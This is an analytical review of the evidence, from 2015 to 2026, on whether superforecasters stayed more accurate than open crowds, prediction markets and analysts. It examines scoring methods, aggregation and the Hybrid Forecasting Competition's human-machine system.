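# Did the superforecaster advantage hold up after the original tournament? Evidence from 2015 to 2026

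## What the original tournament showed and what a later test must measure

Judgmental forecasting means assigning numerical probabilities to future events by weighing evidence rather than by running a statistical model. In a forecasting tournament, organisers measure this skill by putting the same questions, each with a clear deadline, to many people and scoring every probability once the outcome is clear. The best-known example is Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), which ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded it, and five university-based teams competed on several hundred questions about elections, wars, treaties and markets. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It coined the term "Superforecaster" for the roughly 2% of its volunteers with the best scores.

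Superforecasters have since become a commercial product and a benchmark for other forecasters. Whether they deserve that standing outside ACE depends partly on what ACE measured, which is more complicated than popular accounts suggest.

### Picking the top 2%

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. Year 1 began in September 2011 with 2,246 participants. The project assigned them at random to conditions that differed in training and in whether people worked alone, worked in teams, or traded in a prediction market, where the price of a contract serves as the probability. After 85 questions had closed, the project took the 60 top performers, five from each condition, and put them in five teams of 12. These teams received 114 new questions in Year 2. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*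 (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) reports that, to qualify, a forecaster had to answer at least 45 questions and finish in the top 2% of their condition. If someone declined, the place went to the next in line.

The second year mattered because of regression to the mean. A single year's score reflects both skill and luck, and people at the top of a ranking tend to have had plenty of both. Their luck does not carry over, so their next score should fall towards the average, and the more luck contributed to the ranking, the further it should fall. If a thousand people guess coin tosses, 20 of them will make up the top 2%, but the following year those 20 will on average do no better than the rest. Some of the experts the project consulted expected the same of the Superforecasters.

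### The Brier score

ACE measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it happens. The original version of the score counts the error on both possible outcomes:

(1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18

This version runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong). A simpler version counts only the first term, runs from 0 to 1, and gives the same forecast 0.09. If the event had not happened, the forecast would have scored 0.98 on the first scale and 0.49 on the second. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.5 on the first scale and 0.25 on the second.

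Published work uses both scales, sometimes on the same page. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) prints the two-term formula for a 60% forecast that comes true, which yields 0.32, but gives the one-term answer, 0.16. For yes-or-no questions, switching scales doubles or halves the absolute difference between two groups' scores but leaves the percentage difference unchanged. A reader who compares scores from papers that use different scales can easily mistake the factor of two between the scales for a forecasting advantage.

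ACE scored forecasters on every day a question stayed open, carrying the last forecast forward, and then averaged the daily scores. In an example from Horowitz and colleagues, a forecaster says 60% for 15 days and 85% for the next 15, after which the event happens. The daily scores are 0.32 for the first 15 days and 0.045 for the rest, and the average is 0.1825. Forecasters therefore score better by reaching the right answer early and by returning to update their forecasts.

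### What happened in Year 2

The Superforecasters kept their advantage in Year 2. The table gives average Brier scores from Mellers and colleagues, on the 0 to 2 scale, for that year's questions that stayed open at least a month.

| When the forecast was made | Superforecasters | Trained teams | Untrained individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
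| Last week | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

In the middle period, the Superforecasters' error was about a third lower than that of trained teams and about half that of untrained individuals. The abstract of *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that they maintained their accuracy two years in a row, across hundreds of questions.

Individual Superforecasters kept their status less reliably than the group average suggests. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, cites Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, which reports that about 70% of Superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next and that the year-to-year correlation in accuracy across all forecasters was 0.65. If results had depended only on luck, only about 2% would have kept their status.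 But about 30% lost it, so there was some regression to the mean, and something else must have kept the group's average up.

The most likely candidate is the teams. Horowitz and colleagues compared forecasters who had just made the cut with those who had just missed it. The two groups were nearly equal in skill, but only one was invited to join top teams. The invitation alone improved accuracy in the following year by 0.265 standard deviations, with scores standardized within each question (standard error 0.035). Part of the Superforecasters' measured advantage in ACE therefore came from being placed on online teams with other very good forecasters.

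Effort is harder to separate out. Superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams and 1.4 for people working alone. They also answered 95 questions on average, compared with 61 for regular team members. Because forecasts were scored daily, updating that often was bound to help. Frequent updating can be considered part of skill, since the other participants were free to do it too. But a later test that collects only one forecast per question removes one source of the Superforecasters' advantage.

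### Better people or a better crowd?

Everything so far concerns individuals, but the buyer of a forecast usually gets an aggregate, a single probability computed from many people's forecasts. A group of better forecasters does not necessarily produce a better aggregate. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, and a large crowd of ordinary forecasters has more errors to cancel and more information to pool. It can therefore match a small group whose members are individually more accurate.

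In ACE, research teams competed with aggregate forecasts. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that their project's best algorithms were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts, and beat the simple average of a control group by 60% and the other research teams by 40%. Much of the winning margin came from the statistical method used to combine forecasts. The paper attributes a 35% gain over plain averaging to the aggregation algorithm, on top of gains of roughly 10% each from recruitment, training and collaborative work.

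A large part of that algorithm was extremizing, which moves an aggregate closer to 0% or 100%. The reasoning is that an average is too cautious when people hold different evidence. If ten forecasters each say 70%, for ten different reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons would go higher. The project averaged the log odds of the forecasts and multiplied the result by a factor estimated from past data, which is the same as raising the odds to a power. With a power of 2, for illustration, ten forecasts of 70% (odds of 7 to 3) become odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. The project also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. An expert whom Kokotajlo interviewed thought that newer data made extremizing's success in the tournament look like a fluke. One would expect extremizing to bring small gains in accuracy most of the time and a large loss now and then.

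The Superforecasters seem to have needed little help from elaborate weighting. Tetlock and colleagues report that the group's simple average in Year 2 beat every other research programme and the targets IARPA had set for Year 4. According to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters smashed all accuracy records in their first-ever competition*, the plain median of these few dozen people roughly matched the project's best algorithm, which used elaborate weighting and also drew on some 1,200 other forecasters.

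In *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared small elite crowds more directly with larger, less selective ones, in both prediction markets and team-based polls. The small elite crowds were more accurate, while markets and polls were about equally accurate. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, likewise conclude that the skill of the people in a crowd may matter more than how their forecasts are elicited or combined. This is good evidence on the second question, but the 2024 study used the Good Judgment Project's own tournament data, so it cannot show that the result holds elsewhere.

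### The 30% claim

No published comparison supports, as stated, the most famous statistic about Superforecasters: that they beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%.

The figure goes back to a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, which cited an unnamed participant in the project. The study people usually cite as its source came later. In it, Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues compared the project's forecasts on 139 questions from Year 3 of ACE with those of a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where analysts traded with play money. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022), a review for the research consultancy Arb, re-examined that study. The analysts' market had a Brier score of 0.23, and the project's best algorithm scored 0.15, about 35% lower.

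That algorithm, "All Surveys Logit", pooled forecasts from thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen Superforecasters, weighted them by past accuracy and other traits, and extremized the result. The comparison therefore involved both different forecasters and different ways of combining their forecasts. The method of combining them probably explains much of the difference in accuracy, because the project's own prediction market performed about as well as the analysts' market, and a simple average of its forecasters did notably worse. Goldstein's team also picked the winning algorithm after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.

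Arb's review at first repeated part of the error by describing the algorithm's forecasts as the Superforecasters' own. The reviewers corrected the text after a commenter objected and Good Judgment Inc., the company that succeeded the project, confirmed that the study had no Superforecaster-only pool. The confusion is forgivable because the project's leaders had encouraged it. The 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues still says that intelligent lay people could be 30% more accurate than professional analysts.

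Two Good Judgment executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, now also credit the advantage, which they put at 34.7%, to the project's "best methods" rather than to Superforecasters. They add that a Superforecaster-only market did exist in Year 4, and that its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of All Surveys Logit on the same questions. They call this the closest the available data come to a comparison with the analysts.

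*Superforecasting* puts the lead of Superforecaster teams over the project's prediction markets at 15% to 30%. If those markets were about as accurate as the analysts' market, the Superforecasters may well have led the analysts by a similar margin. But this inference combines results from different years and different questions, and nobody knows how many of the analysts were forecasting within their own specialities. A 30% lead over the analysts could therefore be roughly right, but it has not been measured directly.

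### Who counts as a Superforecaster now

Good Judgment Inc. owns "Superforecaster" as a registered trademark and certifies new ones. Candidates usually qualify through Good Judgment Open, its public website, where anyone can forecast and receive scores. Warren Hatch, the company's chief executive, writes in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that candidates must forecast on at least 100 questions there before the company will consider them. He also insists that the word refers to a team-based process and is not a synonym for being good at forecasting.

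The distinction matters most for the Pro Forecasters of Metaculus, a rival platform, because outsiders often confuse them with Superforecasters. Metaculus selects its Pros based on several years of forecasts on its own site. Each has at least 176 resolved questions, the median Pro has more than 900, and by the platform's estimate all of them have ranked in its top 0.1%. On paper, that is a stricter requirement than the one for Superforecasters. However, the two groups earned their records on different questions against different rivals, so the thresholds can't be used to tell which group is better, and a result for one group can't be assumed to hold for the other. Even results for Superforecasters need some caution, since one certified last year never competed in ACE.

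### What a fair test needs

Hatch asks for the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules, and for enough questions to make the comparison meaningful. The ACE data show how a single question can distort a small comparison. One Year 1 question asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly before the end of 2011. Good forecasters started near 20% and drifted down, until a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death in December. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than untrained individuals at 1.31. If only one side in a ten-question comparison had faced that question, it would have contributed 0.144 to that side's average, more than the 0.09 gap between Superforecasters and trained teams in the middle weeks of Year 2.

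Forecast dates matter just as much. In the table above, a trained team member in the last week (0.16) beats a Superforecaster in the first week (0.25), so a test that samples one group a few weeks later than the other can reverse the ranking.

Comparable effort is the hardest condition to meet. Random assignment, which IARPA used again in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition of 2017 to 2020, can equalise tools and incentives, but it cannot make a casual volunteer return to a question eight times. A study should at least report how often each group updated its forecasts and how much it was paid.

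The scorer should also have no stake in the result. In ACE, IARPA released the questions and held every team to the same metric. Good Judgment Inc., which sells Superforecasters' forecasts, published its own comparison with a public crowd in a 2021 white paper. Even a company that does this honestly must make choices that affect the result, such as which questions to include, which days to count and how to treat skipped questions. For example, the Good Judgment Project filled in the average score for skipped questions when choosing its top teams, whereas Horowitz and colleagues counted only the questions people had answered when measuring those teams' performance.

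## Superforecasters against open crowds and markets: Good Judgment Open, Metaculus and others

Karvetski's *Superforecasters* (2021), a Good Judgment Inc. white paper, is the most detailed comparison of Superforecasters with an open crowd since ACE ended. It used 108 questions that the company had posted over six years on both its Superforecaster platform and Good Judgment Open. The questions covered elections, economic policy, COVID-19 and other geopolitical events, and stayed open for 214 days on average. In total, 219 Superforecasters and 14,179 Good Judgment Open users made a forecast on at least one of the questions.

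To keep the timing fair, Karvetski used only days on which at least one person from each group had forecast on the same question, which gave 16,358 pairs of question and day. Karvetski averaged the scores within each group for each pair, then averaged those results over all the pairs. The same analysis was then repeated with a single aggregate forecast per group.

| Measure (lower is better, except spread) | Superforecasters | Good Judgment Open users |
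|---|---|---|
| Average error of individual forecasts (0 to 2) | 0.166 | 0.259 |
| Average error of the aggregate forecast (0 to 2) | 0.146 | 0.195 |
| Average gap between stated probability and actual frequency | 0.014 | 0.068 |
| Spread of forecasts on the same question and day (standard deviation) | 0.046 | 0.102 |

Individual Superforecasters' error was 35.9% lower than that of individuals in the open crowd, but their aggregate error was only 25.1% lower. Aggregation removed a quarter of the open crowd's error and only an eighth of the Superforecasters', which narrowed the absolute gap from 0.093 to 0.049. The aggregate comparison is the more relevant one for anyone deciding whether to pay for Superforecasters or poll a free crowd.

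Even so, the average individual Superforecaster (0.166) beat the open crowd's aggregate (0.195), which is surprising because individuals rarely beat averages. But the crowd may have been small. On the matched days, Good Judgment Open users made 92,155 forecasts, or between five and six per question per day, and Superforecasters made about three. Karvetski doesn't say whether each day's aggregate also included forecasts from earlier days. If it didn't, the typical crowd was about six people, and we can learn little from the comparison about how well thousands could forecast together.

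The calibration results favor the Superforecasters most. When Good Judgment Open users put an outcome near zero (0.4% on average), it happened 6.5% of the time. Superforecasters did not show this overconfidence. They also gave higher probabilities to outcomes that happened (an average of 74%, compared with 68% for the open crowd) and lower probabilities to those that didn't (12%, compared with 16%). These figures come from all 167,622 forecasts and are not matched by day. If Superforecasters did more of their updating close to the deadline, when many answers are obvious, timing explains some of this lead.

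### Weak points in the design

Good Judgment was scoring its own product, and the white paper does not specify whether the 108 questions were all the questions the two sites had in common.

The difference in effort is a larger problem. Superforecasters made almost 11 forecasts per question and worked on 25 questions on average, compared with 2.8 forecasts and fewer than three questions for Good Judgment Open users. Matching by day means that nobody lost points for an out-of-date forecast, but it can't remove the benefit of having followed a question for months. A Superforecaster's tenth update may have been paired with another user's first forecast. The open group also included people who tried only one question, and the company had already promoted some of the site's best users to Superforecaster. A comparison with Good Judgment Open users who updated just as often would have been more informative.

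The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 16,358 pairs come from only 108 questions, about 150 days for each, and forecasts usually change little from one day to the next. If the open crowd was badly wrong on one question for six months, that mistake could count about 180 times. Karvetski calls the Superforecasters "significantly more accurate" but reports no statistical test or margin of error. A gap this wide over 108 questions is unlikely to be pure luck, but its true size is much less certain than reporting it to three decimal places suggests.

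Karvetski interprets the narrow spread of the Superforecasters' forecasts as low "noise", meaning that they turn the same evidence into similar probabilities. This could be right, but the spread could also be narrow because Superforecasters discuss questions with one another, and people who have read each other's reasoning tend to agree whether or not they are correct. Shared errors would also help explain why aggregating their forecasts improved accuracy so little.

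Karvetski also found that the Superforecasters' lead grew as questions got harder, but the method partly guarantees this result because it sorted the days by the open crowd's error. When the open crowd scored 0.5, equivalent to saying 50%, Superforecasters averaged 0.28. When the open crowd scored 2.0, the worst score possible, they averaged 1.22. If two equally good crowds made unrelated mistakes, crowd B would look better on crowd A's worst days, because most of B's bad days would fall elsewhere. The reverse would happen if the days were sorted by B's errors. A fair version would rank the questions by a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on either group's score.

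The claim about foresight has a similar problem. Good Judgment Open users had a higher average error 30 days before a question resolved than Superforecasters had at any point up to 300 days before. But only long-running questions have forecasts 300 days out, so the averages at 30 and 300 days cover different sets of questions.

### Interest rates

Since then, the company has promoted its record on central banks more than any other. The exchange operator CME has a tool called FedWatch that uses the prices of interest-rate futures to estimate the probabilities of US Federal Reserve decisions. In early December 2025, Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Fed* claimed that Superforecasters would finish the year about twice as accurate as both CME futures and Polymarket, a prediction market, if the Fed cut rates that month as expected. On 12 December, the company announced that Superforecasters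 had beaten the futures for a third year in a row.

Joel Suss, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, has also tracked this contest. In an October 2025 article quoted in Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar*, he found that Superforecasters had beaten the market in 2023, in 2024 and in 2025 so far. Another of his articles, summarised in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, reports that they were 30% ahead of the futures on average in 2024 and 2025. This is some of the best evidence for a lasting advantage, since the newspaper doesn't sell the forecasts.

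"Twice as accurate" and "30% more accurate" are hard to compare, because ratios become unstable when both sides are nearly certain. On the 0 to 2 scale, a forecast of 92% for an event that happens scores 0.013, and a forecast of 96% scores 0.003. The second is four times as accurate, but the difference would change few decisions. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026), in September 2025 Superforecasters held at 100% for a rate cut while the market stayed in the low 90s. They were right, but moving from 92% to 100% improves the score by 0.013 if the cut comes and worsens it by 0.31 if it doesn't. With eight scheduled Fed meetings a year, it would take a long time to learn whether that much confidence was justified.

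The company attributes the lead to Superforecasters not overreacting. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices moved to imply a much higher chance that the Fed would stop raising rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and the Fed did raise rates again. Futures may also be easy to beat, because traders use them to insure against losses as well as to bet on what they expect. And Superforecasters can start from the market's number and change it only when they see a reason to, so they need only a little extra insight to beat it.

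Prediction markets should be a tougher test. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compared Superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 meetings of the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan. Across 1,756 daily forecasts, Superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159, and Superforecasters did better on 76% of days. Karvetski also averaged scores within each meeting first so that long-running questions didn't dominate, a check the 2021 white paper lacked. Superforecasters still did better, with a score of 0.102 against Polymarket's 0.126.

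Karvetski reports that Polymarket's error was 18% and 24% higher than the Superforecasters' on the two measures. The Superforecasters' lead was 15% and 19% if calculated as a reduction in the rival's error, as in the white paper. That is smaller than their lead over Good Judgment Open's aggregate, as one would expect against traders with money at stake. Polymarket had no data for some meetings, including the Fed's meeting of 30 April and 1 May 2024, but Karvetski used every day when both sides had a forecast. CME futures and Polymarket may not be the strongest rivals available. Angelo (2026), in *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions*, reports a study in which Kalshi, another prediction market, beat professional forecasters on the same kind of question.

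### The 2026 Senate races

The newest comparison is also one of the weakest. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), published the day after the November 2026 US midterm elections, compared forecasts from the day before the vote for 16 races. Superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101. The published probabilities imply that these scores are on the 0 to 1 scale. Alaska was still undecided, and the scores assumed that the Democrat, Mary Peltola, would win. If the Republican won there, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

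Iowa alone accounted for about two fifths of the gap. Superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance, Polymarket gave 43%, and the Democrat won. Superforecasters also gave higher chances than Polymarket to the Democrats in Ohio, Michigan, Kansas and South Carolina, all of whom won. Polling errors tend to run in the same direction across states, so these were hardly independent successes. Superforecasters favoured the Democrats slightly more than Polymarket did, in a year when Democrats did better than either expected in several close races. If Republicans had done better than expected instead, Polymarket would probably have been more accurate.

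*What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?* scored several forecasters on the 2022 midterms and put Metaculus first. But the paper focuses on how little one election can settle, and very roughly estimates that a similar result would have to recur 10 to 50 times before the difference became statistically significant.

### Contests with acquaintances and newspaper readers

Good Judgment's track-record page (copied in Longterm Wiki's *The Superforecasters Track Record*) claims that Superforecasters beat "both client experts & a crowd-wisdom group" at forecasting a new administration's policies. ClearerThinking, which helped run the contest after the 2016 US election, published its own account. According to Moore (2018), the supposed experts were about 20 people who knew one of the study's designers and wanted to get better at forecasting. In the discussion of their review,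 technicalities and Yagudin noted that people have wrongly advertised this as a contest with experts.

The third group consisted of workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who had limited time for each forecast. On a scoring rule where higher is better, the median scores were 95.47% for the Superforecasters, 87.3% for the acquaintances and 84.68% for the Mechanical Turk workers. Only 30 questions had resolved by then, and only two of the events had happened, both about Donald Trump's approval rating. All three groups gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% on every question. The Mechanical Turk workers scored lower mainly because they gave too much probability to events that never happened. With so few events happening, a habit of answering "probably not" would earn nearly the same score as real insight, and 30 questions were too few to distinguish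 the two.

The *Financial Times* ran a similar contest in 2023, with 95 Superforecasters and about 8,500 readers. The company's summary, stored as Longterm Wiki's *Superforecasters Financial Times 2023*, gives the Superforecasters 0.91 and the readers 0.73 over nine questions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Superforecasters had an advantage in that comparison because they kept updating all year, while the readers' poll closed early. The company also made a fairer comparison, using the two groups' initial forecasts as of 2 February, and the Superforecasters were ahead on eight of the nine questions. Nine questions is a small sample, but if the groups had been equally good and the questions unrelated, a result at least that strong would have come up about 2% of the time.

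### Metaculus and the prediction contests

No published test seems to score Superforecasters and Metaculus on the same questions, on the same days and with comparable effort. The closest are two contests that the blogger Scott Alexander ran on his site, Astral Codex Ten. In the first, 508 people gave probabilities for 71 events in 2022. The site's *Who Predicted 2023?* describes the second, in which about 3,300 people did the same for 50 events in 2023. Entrants were supposed to spend no more than five minutes on each question. The table shows where various forecasts would have ranked among the entrants.

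| Forecast | 2022 percentile | 2023 percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Median individual superforecaster | 84th | 70th |
| Average of all entrants | 84th | 95th |
| Aggregate of superforecasters only | 97th | between 95th and 98th |
| Prediction markets (Manifold only in 2023) | 99.5th | 89th |
| Metaculus | not included | 99.5th |

The 2022 superforecasters were 12 of "Tetlock's picks". The 56 in 2023 had earned the label somewhere, usually by doing well in an earlier tournament, so some may be skilled forecasters with no connection to Good Judgment.

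In both years, the aggregate of a few superforecasters beat the aggregate of everyone. All the entrants answered the same questions under the same time limit, and the scorers had no commercial interest in the result. This makes the contests better evidence on whether a selected crowd beats an open one than most of what the company has published. The margin is hard to judge because percentiles show rank, not accuracy, and near the top a small improvement can move a forecast up many places. The 2023 superforecasters were less impressive individually, as the median member did worse than 30% of the entrants, most of whom were readers of a blog.

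The contest's design can't support Alexander's conclusion that Metaculus beats superforecasters. The superforecasters had five minutes per question in January. Metaculus users could take as long as they liked, and Alexander scored the platform at a point between the January deadline and a later one in February. Alexander had made the same objection to the prediction markets' win the year before. The Metaculus figure also came from an algorithm that gives more weight to users with good records, so the crowd behind it was partly selected too. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320*, Alexander reported that the 2023 scoring rule had been ambiguous and that another reading of it produced different winners, but gave no new percentiles for the groups. By 2025, when Alexander was running the contest with Metaculus, Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest* focused more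 on how bots would rank against top human entrants.

### Would Metaculus do better with only its best users?

A Metaculus employee tested this on 1,033 of the platform's yes-or-no questions, each with at least 50 forecasters; 175 of them had at least 200. For each question, the analyst ranked its forecasters by reputation score, which reflects how they had done against other users on earlier questions. The analyst then recalculated the Community Prediction, the platform's public aggregate, using only the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 forecasters. The Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

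The small elite never clearly beat the full Community Prediction, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters it did worse on average. Five top users did worse even than the crowd without them. Groups of 20 or more top users did beat the remaining crowd, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. Metaculus's own algorithm mostly did beat the Community Prediction. It kept every forecaster, gave more weight to those with good records and extremized the result. Past performance was therefore useful information, but discarding the rest of the crowd lost more accuracy than it gained.

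This appears to contradict the finding from ACE that small elite crowds are more accurate than large ones. The difference may lie in how the elites worked. In ACE, top forecasters joined teams and kept returning to their questions. The Metaculus elite were grouped together only by the analyst. They hadn't agreed to work together, weren't paid to do so, and may have forecast only once. In a crowd of 200, somebody has usually reacted to this week's news, while a group of ten can easily be left with forecasts from months ago. When a reader asked whether such stale forecasts could explain the whole result, the analyst thought they probably explained a sizeable part. The reputation score is also an imperfect measure of skill, since it partly reflects how much someone participates. The analysis is a reason to be wary of selecting forecasters from a leaderboard, but it provides little evidence about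 Superforecasters working as a team.

Even a real team of people with strong records can lose. Technicalities and Yagudin mention CSET-Foretell, a tournament on technology and security run by a research centre at Georgetown University, where a team that included Yagudin had a relative Brier score four times better than the official "top forecaster" team's. A relative score measures how far someone is ahead of other participants, so the team's error wasn't necessarily a quarter as large. This is also a single result, reported in a footnote by a member of the winning team, and it is unclear from the footnote how many of the "top forecasters" were Superforecasters.

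## The Hybrid Forecasting Competition: randomised trials with newly recruited forecasters

In nearly all the comparisons so far, people chose where to forecast and whom to forecast with. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC), IARPA's successor to ACE, the organisers randomly assigned forecasters to three research teams, which competed to combine human judgement with statistical models. The Good Judgment Project recruited its own volunteers and had years to identify the good forecasters among them, whereas each HFC team received a random share of newcomers and had six to eight months to do the same.

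HFC tests whether a team can find skilled forecasters among new recruits, and whether statistical models can make up for a shortage of them. The original Superforecasters were not one of the competing groups, so the results cannot show whether they kept their advantage.

### Volunteers and paid workers

One of the three teams, led by the University of Southern California, has published detailed results for its system, SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events). The first season, in 2018, had 188 questions and relied on unpaid volunteers, most of whom never took part. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) reports that 1,939 people assigned to SAGE completed a set of tests lasting about 50 minutes. Only 559 of them then made a forecast, and 326 made five or more.

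To fill the gap, the organisers began adding paid workers from Mechanical Turk in May 2018. Beger and Ward (2018), in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, compared the two groups over the next three months, when the paid workers made five of every six human forecasts. Volunteers had an average Brier score of 0.32, the team's automated model 0.39 and the paid workers 0.43. Volunteers also did better among people who saw no charts or models, on questions for which no data series was available, scoring 0.31 against the paid workers' 0.45, so better tools do not explain their lead. But Beger and Ward did not adjust for how close to the deadline each forecast was made, so timing could account for part of the difference.

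For the second season, from April to November 2019, the organisers used only Mechanical Turk workers and more than doubled the number of questions, to 398. SAGE had 547 forecasters, who earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts, plus small prizes for accuracy. The control group, another 538 people from the same pool, forecast without charts or models on a separate platform run by HFC's test team. The trial therefore had an independent scorer and an unusually clean baseline, though that baseline was probably easier to beat than the volunteer crowds of ACE.

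On many questions, forecasters had to predict a range, such as where the price of gold would end up. For these, the organisers used a version of the Brier score that penalises near misses less than far ones. It splits the ordered options at each boundary, scores every split as a yes-or-no question and averages the results. Suppose there are four ranges and the highest is correct. A forecaster who put 25% on it and 75% on the range just below scores 0.375. One who put the 75% on the lowest range instead scores 1.125, which is what both would get under the ordinary Brier score.

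### How SAGE combined people and models

*Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2019 version of SAGE. About 45% of the questions concerned a quantity with a regular data series, such as an interest rate or an oil price. For these, SAGE found the data automatically and extrapolated them with standard time-series models. HFC's rules forbade the team from choosing or tuning models by hand for individual questions, and new data sources sometimes arrived only a couple of hours before the questions that depended on them. Under these conditions, simple models generally did better than complex ones.

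The team randomly assigned its own forecasters to conditions B, C and D, and the separate control group was condition A. People in condition B saw charts of past data and relevant news. Those in C also saw a model's forecast, and those in D could change the model and the period of data it used. Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the 398 questions, so on most questions the conditions hardly differed.

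SAGE then combined everyone's forecasts into one. It kept only the most recent 40% of forecasts on each question and gave less weight to the older ones in that group. It gave more weight to people who had a good record, updated often and in small steps, or wrote longer explanations with sources and figures. The most successful version made the combined forecast slightly less extreme early in the season and slightly more extreme by the end, after the team had seen more results.

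Finally, the system added the machine forecast as if several more people had made it. A time-series model counted as eight forecasters of average skill, and the weaker models used for other questions counted as four. Ignoring the other adjustments, a time-series model would have half the total weight on a question with eight average forecasters, but only a tenth on a question with 72. The models therefore had the most influence on questions that few people had forecast.

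### Where the 10% gain came from

SAGE's best official method finished with an average Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% lower than the 0.3398 for the best method using only the control group. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* page gives the same percentage as the programme's main accomplishment. The standardised difference (Cohen's d) was 0.126, or about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual conventions. If d was calculated from question-by-question differences and the questions were independent, the gap is roughly two and a half standard errors from zero, so luck is unlikely to explain it.

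Each side could run up to 100 versions of its method in parallel, and these scores are for the version that turned out best, so they overstate both sides' accuracy. Among the experimental versions, where the teams could try riskier ideas, the gap was slightly smaller (0.3052 against 0.3325).

A more serious complication is that SAGE's winning method also used the control group's forecasts, so it drew on 1,085 people while the control method had only 538. Benjamin and colleagues reran the season with parts of the system removed to see how much each part contributed.

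| Forecasts used with SAGE's method | Improvement over the best control method | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Control group only | 0.010 | about 31% |
| Control group and SAGE's forecasters | 0.032 | about 97% |
| Both groups and machine forecasts | 0.033 | 100% |

Almost a third of the gain came from using a better method to combine the same people's forecasts. Most of the rest appeared when the team added SAGE's own forecasters, and adding the models directly contributed only about 3%.

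The models may have been worth more than 3%, because 357 of SAGE's 547 forecasters were in conditions that displayed model output, and their forecasts may already reflect some of what the models contributed. But adding SAGE's forecasters also doubled the size of the crowd, which would be expected to help even if none of them had seen a model. Separating the two effects would have required a human-only crowd of 1,085 people, which the trial didn't have.

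On questions for which SAGE's strongest model was available, aggregate forecasts from people who could see model forecasts had 6% less error than those from people who could not. Adding models at the final stage improved accuracy by another 2% to 3%. None of these separate effects was statistically significant. HFC therefore provides good evidence that the whole system beat its baseline, but much weaker evidence that combining human and model forecasts was the reason.

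The models were more useful when there were fewer forecasters. When the team removed random groups of forecasters to simulate having too many questions for the people available, aggregates that included a model lost less accuracy than aggregates without one. The models' errors also differed from people's. The correlation between the best model's scores and those of a strong human aggregate was only 0.3 on the questions both had answered.

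Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, exploit that kind of difference with a much simpler rule, which they tested on six datasets, including forecasts from HFC. One person and one machine each give a yes-or-no answer, and a second person decides only if they disagree. If people are right with probability p, the machine with probability q, and their errors are unrelated, the rule gives the right answer with probability

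p² + 2pq(1 − p)

When the machine is as accurate as a person, the rule is as accurate as a three-person majority vote. Across the six datasets, which also covered skin cancer, deepfakes and criminal rearrest, the rule needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions than a majority vote and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate. The rule produces a decision rather than a probability, so these results cannot be compared with Brier scores.

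### Did seeing a model make people better?

The next table shows individual scores in 2019, standardised within each question so that zero is average and lower is better. The last column gives the score at the boundary of the best quarter.

| Condition | Mean | Median | Best-quarter boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: control | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| B: charts | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| C: charts and model | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
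| D: adjustable model | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The typical SAGE forecaster did no better than the typical member of the control group, and the median SAGE score was somewhat worse. People with access to a model did better than those without one only near the top of the rankings. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that model forecasts help skilled forecasters, who know when to trust them, but not average ones. Letting people adjust the model added little, and they rarely did so.

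Their explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Scores in condition C were also more spread out than in any other group, with a standard deviation of 1.14 compared with 0.96 in the control group. A wider spread moves the best scores further from the average even if nobody has become more skilful. A better test would identify skilled forecasters from earlier questions and compare their performance on later questions with and without a model.

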